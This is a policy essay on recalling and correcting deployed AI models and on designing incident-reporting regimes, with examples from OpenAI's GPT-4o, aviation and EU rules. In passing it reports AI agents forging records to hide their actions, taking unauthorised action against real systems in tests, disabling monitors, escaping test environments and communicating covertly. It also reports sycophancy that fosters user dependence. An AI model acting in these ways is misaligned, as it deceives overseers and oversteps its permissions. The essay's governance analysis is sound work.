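OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials go well, and to announce small updates, since it had not announced this one. It also planned an extra round of testing with volunteers. These are the company's own promises, and no authority is known to have ordered the reversal or checked the restored version. OpenAI's account includes no measurements of how sycophantic either version was.

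### When the earlier version has the same fault

Rolling back an update works best when the update introduced the fault, but this one seems to have made an existing fault worse. In March 2025, weeks before the update, OpenAI's leaders received many emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Nolan reported that earlier GPT models and other companies' chatbots had also flattered users to some degree. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

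If it is unclear whether returning to an earlier version would help, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing one or more of the earlier versions too. But when every version has the fault to some degree, that would mean closing the service. The company will probably leave the least bad version running while it trains a better one. An old version also lacks any other repairs the company has made since.

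### When users want the old model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. This was a product change rather than a recall, although OpenAI also said GPT-5 was less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13 per cent described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to it. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice. The posts illustrate the reactions a company may face within hours of removing a popular model, but they came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how common these feelings were among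 ChatGPT's users.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers users' attachment to a model a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If such a model were harming people, those most at risk might object most strongly to a recall.

OpenAI next tried a narrower correction. By late September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model regardless of which one the user had selected, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), an analysis of 61,846 posts about GPT-4o. This protected users in the riskiest conversations without removing the model, but it became another grievance in the protest.

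OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and OpenAI (2026) had given its newer models more of the warmth that people missed. This was a considerate way to retire a product, but it took six months, which would be far too long if the model were dangerous.

### A model inside other companies' products

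The February retirement applied to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said the models would remain available through the API, which lets other companies' software use them. People who lost access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT might therefore still have encountered it in another company's app. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* also gives organisations that rely on an older model a limited time to adapt.

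In an emergency, a developer could also close the API. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could break customers' products and, in certain industries, cause deaths or serious economic harm. Customers may also move to a competitor, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate. The researchers recommend that contracts allow for such corrections from the start, and that safety-critical customers have a substitute ready, such as a less capable model or human staff.

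A model is easiest to withdraw before anyone depends on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that generated false information, after three days. Neither was yet built into many other products.

The signs that a model is causing harm can also be spread across the developer, the cloud provider and the company that runs the app, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Complaints may go to the company that runs the app, which cannot examine the model, and never reach the developer, which can.

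Repairs can fail to reach users in the same way. Some API customers stay on one version of a model, which protects them from a bad update like the one in April 2025. But a repair to the newest version doesn't help them until they switch to that version.

### What authorities can do about downloaded weights

O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". An open model's developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't install it on other people's computers the way Waymo can update its cars. It may not know whom to warn. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Yet Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, according to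 IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Authorities can still put pressure on hosting sites, commercial users and cloud services. A site like Hugging Face can delete the model's files, which stops new downloads there but leaves existing copies in use. A regulator with the necessary powers can order a company it knows is using the model to stop, and a large company would probably obey. A cloud provider can refuse to run the model, but it first has to recognise the model on a customer's rented computers, and the customer may have retrained and renamed it.

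These measures cannot affect a copy on a private computer or a closed network. Chinese military records that the investigators examined include a project to run models from four developers on a network with no internet connection. The FTC's orders for algorithmic disgorgement cannot affect such copies either.

Criminals would ignore a recall. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cite public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 using a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees also report that an American developer tested the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and found that it could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws by itself. It did so about as well as an American model that was considered too dangerous for general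 release five months earlier. Anyone can remove Zhipu's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

An open model can also make a hosted one unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that someone leaks a powerful model's weights and people use the model to write prompts that get past another company's filters. The second company can't block the attacks fast enough and has to take its own model off the market, while the leaked model stays in circulation.

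### Would removing Chinese models take years?

The House committees warn in their report that once Chinese models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The committees studied Chinese models because they worry about American dependence on China, but a fault in an American open model would be just as hard to recall.

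That estimate rests on an analogy with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, for which Congress set up a $5 billion replacement programme. The committees' chairmen write that replacing an AI model can take "months of work". DoorDash's evidence fits this shorter estimate. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It expected replacing one model embedded in a larger system to take six months, but thought it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

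A nationwide recall may still take years, because somebody has to find the models first. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a customer who read a recall notice for Moonshot's model would not have known that it applied to Composer 2. Officials also cannot rely on spending figures to find such models, because the weights are often free.

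The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. This would help with recalls of models from any country. China already asks that generative AI apps display the filed model they use. The list would not expose people who hide what they run, but most companies in a recall would not want to keep a dangerous model.

### Open weights as evidence

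Copies of an open model make it hard to recall, but they are useful to investigators. If a chatbot built on open weights gives somebody lethal advice, researchers can repeat the conversation hundreds of times on the same version to see how often the advice recurs. They can also examine the model's internals and test a proposed repair. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't quietly replace the model before they start.

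When a developer keeps the only copies of a model, outsiders can lose the ability to test it, as happened with the later GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o on 17 February 2026. Wu found that the most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024, before the flattering update and the worrying emails of March 2025. Researchers therefore have no public way to test how the 2025 model treated a suicidal user. OpenAI may well have kept a copy, and a court could perhaps order the company to let experts use it, but a bereaved family would first have to bring a case.

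An investigator could not answer every question from a model's weights alone. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing only the system prompt, and found that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. The investigator would also need the system prompt, the saved memory, any filters and the log of what the user typed. With an open model, those records belong to whoever ran it, and a small company may not have kept them.

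A developer that hosts its model could offer much of the same benefit by storing each retired version, along with its system prompt and filters, and letting outside investigators run it under supervision. It could then withdraw a dangerous model from the public within a day and still let others find out what went wrong.

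## Which incident-handling structures would work for more capable systems?

Rules that work for today's chatbots and robotaxis may not work for systems that are more capable and far more widely used. A simple model with made-up numbers can illustrate where the rules would come under strain.

Suppose N copies of an AI system are in use, and each causes r harmful events a day. People report a share p of those events. The authority acts once it has k reports, and the correction then takes d days. On average, k/p harmful events happen before k reports arrive, and N·r·d more happen during the correction:

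*expected harmful events = k/p + N·r·d*

If the authority waits for 20 reports before acting and people report a tenth of the events, 200 events occur before it acts. If all the copies together cause 50 events a day and the correction takes 15 days, another 750 occur, for a total of 950.

| Change to the example | Harmful events before the authority acts | Harmful events during the correction | Total |
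|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 750 | 950 |
| People report twice as many events | 100 | 750 | 850 |
| The correction takes 5 days | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| Ten times as many copies are in use | 200 | 7,500 | 7,700 |
| The authority halts the system one day after the 20th report | 200 | 50 | 250 |

Wider deployment increases the harm during the correction but not the harm before the 20 reports arrive. With ten times as many copies in use, the reports arrive in about ten hours instead of four days, but about 200 harmful events still happen first. Better reporting therefore helps most with rarely used systems, and faster correction helps most with widely used ones. In this example, the two kinds of harm are equal at about 13 harmful events a day.

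Most of the deadlines in Chinese, EU and American law set how quickly a company must report an incident. For widely used systems, the model suggests that lawmakers should pay at least as much attention to how quickly somebody must limit the harm.

### When the averages mislead

In the model, harmful events happen independently and at a steady rate. But copies of the same AI system share faults, so they can all fail at once. Fifty harmful events a day add up to 18,250 a year. If a bad update caused them all in one morning, the yearly average would be the same, but the harm would be over before anyone had read the twentieth report.

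The model also fails for a single catastrophe, because it counts a wrong refund and the release of a dangerous virus as one event each, and even an authority that acts on the first report has to wait for the first event. A capable AI system may also hide what it does, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do in 2026 by forging records. If people reported only one event in a thousand, 20,000 events would happen before the authority had its 20 reports.

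Most protection against such events has to come before wide release. The World Internet Conference report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds for action in advance. It also recommends that people be able to take over a system, reduce its functions, restore an earlier version or shut it down.

A developer can also release a model to 1 per cent of users first, which limits the damage from a shared fault. But in the example, a group that small would experience only one harmful event every two days, and 20 reports would take more than a year to arrive. A gradual release therefore works only if the developer watches the first users closely. If it noticed every harmful event and stopped the release after the second, it would stop after about four days.

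### Should authorities rely on companies to report?

The best argument for relying on companies is that they have the logs. A company that runs its own model can count failures, compare them with total use and look for the cause, as Waymo did within weeks. An outside body would need the company's help with all three.

The argument against relying on companies to report incidents is that the same company decides whether a problem is worth reporting. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, also point out that reporting duties cover only what each organisation controls. They studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, but not the United States or China, and found no body whose job is to combine reports about different companies' models. If five companies' models gave the same dangerous medical advice, each company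 could treat its own case as an isolated fault.

Independent testing can reveal some failures without a company's report. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. According to Schwab and colleagues, it recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. But the institute has no power to make a developer change a model. Eleven jurisdictions in the study have an evaluation body, and only the EU's can act on its findings.

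*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. This seems right, because users notice harm that logs don't record. Independent researchers could add more, but many companies' terms of service forbid them to test for safety flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work.

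The California report less convincingly suggests exempting developers from some mandatory reporting if they test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary. Reports are most valuable for failures that the tests missed, so they are still needed for well-tested models.

### Near misses and the flood of reports

Reports of near misses could let an authority act much earlier. Suppose the example also includes ten near misses for every harmful event, and people report a tenth of them. The authority then gets its 20 reports after about 18 harmful events instead of 200, which prevents about 182.

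It also gets 11 times as many reports for each harmful event. If sorting them delays the correction by four days, 200 more harmful events happen, which cancels the benefit. This practical problem is the best argument against a broad duty to report near misses. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber-incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. They would start with a narrow list of reportable events and widen it as officials learn from the reports.

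Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the 20 jurisdictions they studied. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies come closest in substance. Under them, a company should report as soon as an AI incident that could threaten the financial system "may occur". Under the EU's code of practice, a developer reports a near miss promptly only if it concludes that the near miss seriously weakens the case for the model's safety.

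Limiting urgent reporting to a short list of near misses would avoid most of the flood of reports. The list could cover an agent that leaves its test environment, disables a monitor or falsifies a log, whether or not it does any damage. Developers could count the rest and send monthly totals. Officials would have to revise the list often, since nobody can predict every kind of near miss that will matter.

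### What protects a pilot who reports a mistake

Aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, and removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

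A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway has information that could save lives, but also has good reason to keep quiet because they could lose their licence. The design makes reporting less risky by sending the report to NASA, which cannot take away a licence.

A similar reporting system for AI could send reports to a separate body and give limited protection to the people who make them. An engineer who saw AI agents using a shared software store as a message board, for example, could warn an outside body without first persuading a manager. Existing whistleblower protection may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues note that much of it concerns violations of the law, and a dangerous test may break only the company's own policy, or no rule at all.

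The comparison is weaker when the company does the reporting. Protecting a pilot from a penalty does the public little harm, while protecting a large developer could remove an important reason to be careful. Pilots also share the danger because they are on the aircraft, whereas a developer can profit from a product that harms people elsewhere. According to the California report, reporting systems work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. They may therefore work better for agents that escape control, which also threaten the developer, than for chatbots that keep lonely users talking.

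Any protection should therefore cover employees broadly and companies narrowly. A company might avoid a fine for a near miss it reported promptly and in full, but not for later harm if it failed to correct the fault.

### One authority or several

Existing regulators have the advantage of knowing their industries. A bank already answers to a financial supervisor and is likely to follow even the supervisor's informal guidance. Schwab and colleagues found 21 AI provisions for financial services, none of them a formal legal duty, but judged that supervisors could enforce 15 in practice.

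The disadvantage of using an existing reporting system is that it keeps its old definition of an incident. Companies may not have to report an AI failure that leaks no data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has partly addressed this problem by telling companies to use the existing system but naming generative AI and deepfakes as possible grounds for suspicion.

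Splitting reports among agencies can also delay action. If the reports in the example go to five different agencies and each waits for 20 before acting, perhaps 80 to 100 have to arrive before one of them acts. By then, 800 to 1,000 harmful events have happened instead of 200. This matters more for general-purpose models than for older products, because the same fault can appear in a bank, a clinic and a school.

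A single AI authority would see a pattern across sectors sooner, but it could hardly know enough about banking, medicine and cars to judge every remedy. It would probably be better for one office to receive the reports and match them by model, while each sector's agency decides what has to change in its own field. Companies would then need to file only one report. The central office would also need the power to act on the model, because a bank supervisor cannot repair a fault in it.

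### Confidential reports, public findings

Companies will tell an authority more if competitors, hackers and claimants' lawyers can't read the reports. India's guidelines for a national AI incident database take this approach and promise no threat of a penalty for reporting. Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw could also help people exploit it.

But secrecy keeps the warning from others who need it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a prompt which defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from challenging misleading reports.

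Aviation keeps both benefits by protecting the first report and publishing the investigation. After a serious accident, the NTSB investigates the cause and publishes its findings. It is independent of the FAA, which may have approved the faulty design. It can't fine anyone, and American courts can't use its conclusions about the cause in a claim for damages, so its investigators can concentrate on preventing the next accident.

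An equivalent for AI could have studied the Hugging Face break-in without an invitation from OpenAI. It would need the power to demand logs and model versions, choose which period to examine, and publish its findings without the developer's consent. Until companies had fixed the flaw, it could withhold details that would help an attacker.

In some ways, investigating an AI failure would be harder than investigating a plane crash. A crash is obvious and leaves wreckage, and airliners must carry recorders, whereas an AI failure may leave only logs that the developer controls and can delete. NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and by then a developer may have replaced the model twice. An AI investigator would need to publish early warnings within days and the full account later.

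Investigating an AI failure would be easier in another way, because an investigator with the right model version and records can rerun it, which nobody can do with a crash.

### Halting a system before the cause is known

Aviation also shows that regulators can act before they understand a failure. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the model the next day, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Investigators had not yet established the cause, but later found that flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in both crashes.

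The best argument for such a power is that a halt one day after the twentieth report reduces the total number of harmful events from 950 to 250 (last row of the table), even though the engineers need just as long to find the fault.

The best argument against it is that many alarms are false. In the example, a halt prevents 700 harmful events if the alarm is real. If only one alarm in ten is real, the average halt prevents 70, which the authority has to weigh against what users lose. Grounding an airliner inconveniences passengers, who can often take another flight, but shutting down a general-purpose model could interrupt thousands of unrelated products. An official could also use safety as an excuse to halt a service the government dislikes.

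These objections support limiting the power rather than withholding it. An authority could first disable one function or block new users from the model. A full halt could expire after, say, 14 days unless the authority published its reasons and a court or independent panel agreed to extend it. The standard of proof could also depend on the possible harm, and be lower for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon than for one that might give bad tax advice.

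The EU can use its urgent power over general-purpose models only if there is initial evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. But a model can be dangerous even if its provider has followed every rule. The Act already lets authorities intervene against high-risk systems that comply but are still dangerous, and lawmakers could extend this approach to general-purpose models.

No regulator can halt the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so the last reliable chance to stop a dangerous model comes before the developer publishes its weights.

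### Do regulators have enough people?

All of these designs need staff who can read technical reports and test models. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Stan. The whole AI Office has more than 125, according to the European Commission, but many work on other tasks, such as supporting AI research and innovation.

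Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the compliance unit and the unit responsible for the most advanced models have 71 people in total. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all the new posts went to the advanced-models unit, it would have fewer than half of the recommended 160 people.

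Thirty-six people may be enough to follow the few companies that build the most capable models when incidents are rare. They would struggle if several serious incidents happened in the same month, because each investigation needs people who can search logs, test a model and deal with the developer's lawyers. Fire services plan for simultaneous emergencies by borrowing crews from their neighbours. The AI Office can similarly appoint outside experts, but it would help to agree contracts and security clearances before an emergency.

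### What two readiness studies found

The World Internet Conference report's findings suggest that countries are better prepared to notice a problem than to deal with it. The report judged that two thirds of its 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risks, about 40 per cent had them for emergency response and later review, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

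Chinese institutions led the study. The conference grew out of an annual event that the CAC helps organise, and the writing group came from the conference and from research bodies including Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge helped lead the study, and he also chairs the panel of experts who advise the EU's AI Office, as Uuk reports. The study gives no overall scores or rankings, which leaves little room to favour one country.

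Its method is a bigger reason for caution than its authorship. Researchers searched public sources up to 31 August 2026 for 130 specific facts about each country, then used what they found to assign one of five grades on each of 22 topics. A country therefore gets no credit for an arrangement that exists but isn't publicly documented. For AI incidents, rules also count only if they mention AI, so China would probably get no credit for requiring cybersecurity incidents to be reported within one to four hours.

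The test is lenient in other respects. A country counts as relatively stable if it has an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and at least one public record of an authority handling a case. The country does not have to cover near misses, although the topic's title mentions them, so the share of countries that collect near misses could be well below a quarter.

Schwab and colleagues looked at the wording of individual rules for general-purpose AI. For reporting duties, they looked at who receives the report, what event triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Of their 105 records on serious incidents, 78 note the absence of a rule and 27 describe one. Because one jurisdiction can have several records, these figures don't show what share of jurisdictions lack rules. Half of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though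 two of those, France and Germany, are covered by EU law.

Most of the 27 rules are weak. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three give both a deadline and a consequence. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions studied has a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. The study is a working paper and leaves out California's law, so it can't show how rare such duties are worldwide. It does suggest that a developer whose model causes harm in several countries will often have to report it to only one or two of them.

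### Reports that cross borders

If four countries each have five reports of the same fault, together they reach the example's threshold of 20, but none does alone. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, could help them combine their records. It proposes a shared set of information for incident reports, which each country can adapt to its own laws.

A shared form is cheap, does not require countries to agree on how to regulate AI, and would let a company reuse most of one report for several authorities. But it does not oblige anyone to send a report or pass one on. Sidhu and colleagues note that the framework uses the OECD's definition of an incident, so countries that want to exchange near misses would have to add them. They would also need to record the exact model and version in the same way, or an official in Seoul could not tell that a report from Paris concerned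 the same fault.

Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries in the World Internet Conference study had relatively stable arrangements for cross-border notices, case sharing and joint exercises. A new international body might help, but governments are backing different ones. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU supports a separate plan, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation of AI.

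The United States and China have a more limited arrangement. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. No known public document specifies which incidents either side must report, how quickly or to whom.

Such a channel could be most valuable in the first hours of an attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might not know whose agent it was, just as Hugging Face did not know at first, and might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. A quick message saying it was an accident, with technical details the officials could check, might prevent retaliation.

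The channel would probably achieve less, because each government would worry about revealing its weaknesses or its intelligence sources, and either could lie about a deliberate attack. Officials can also share only what they know, and neither country is known to have a national rule that makes developers report every such break-in. In both countries, the government might learn of the incident from the victim.

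The two governments could therefore start by promising only to tell each other when an AI system from one country has entered important computer networks in the other without permission. Each would need a domestic rule requiring developers to report such incidents to a named national office within hours. The governments could then practise their response, as several countries did for a disease outbreak in a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026. A similar exercise for AI would test whether an official in Washington or Beijing can reach the engineers who have the logs, even at night.
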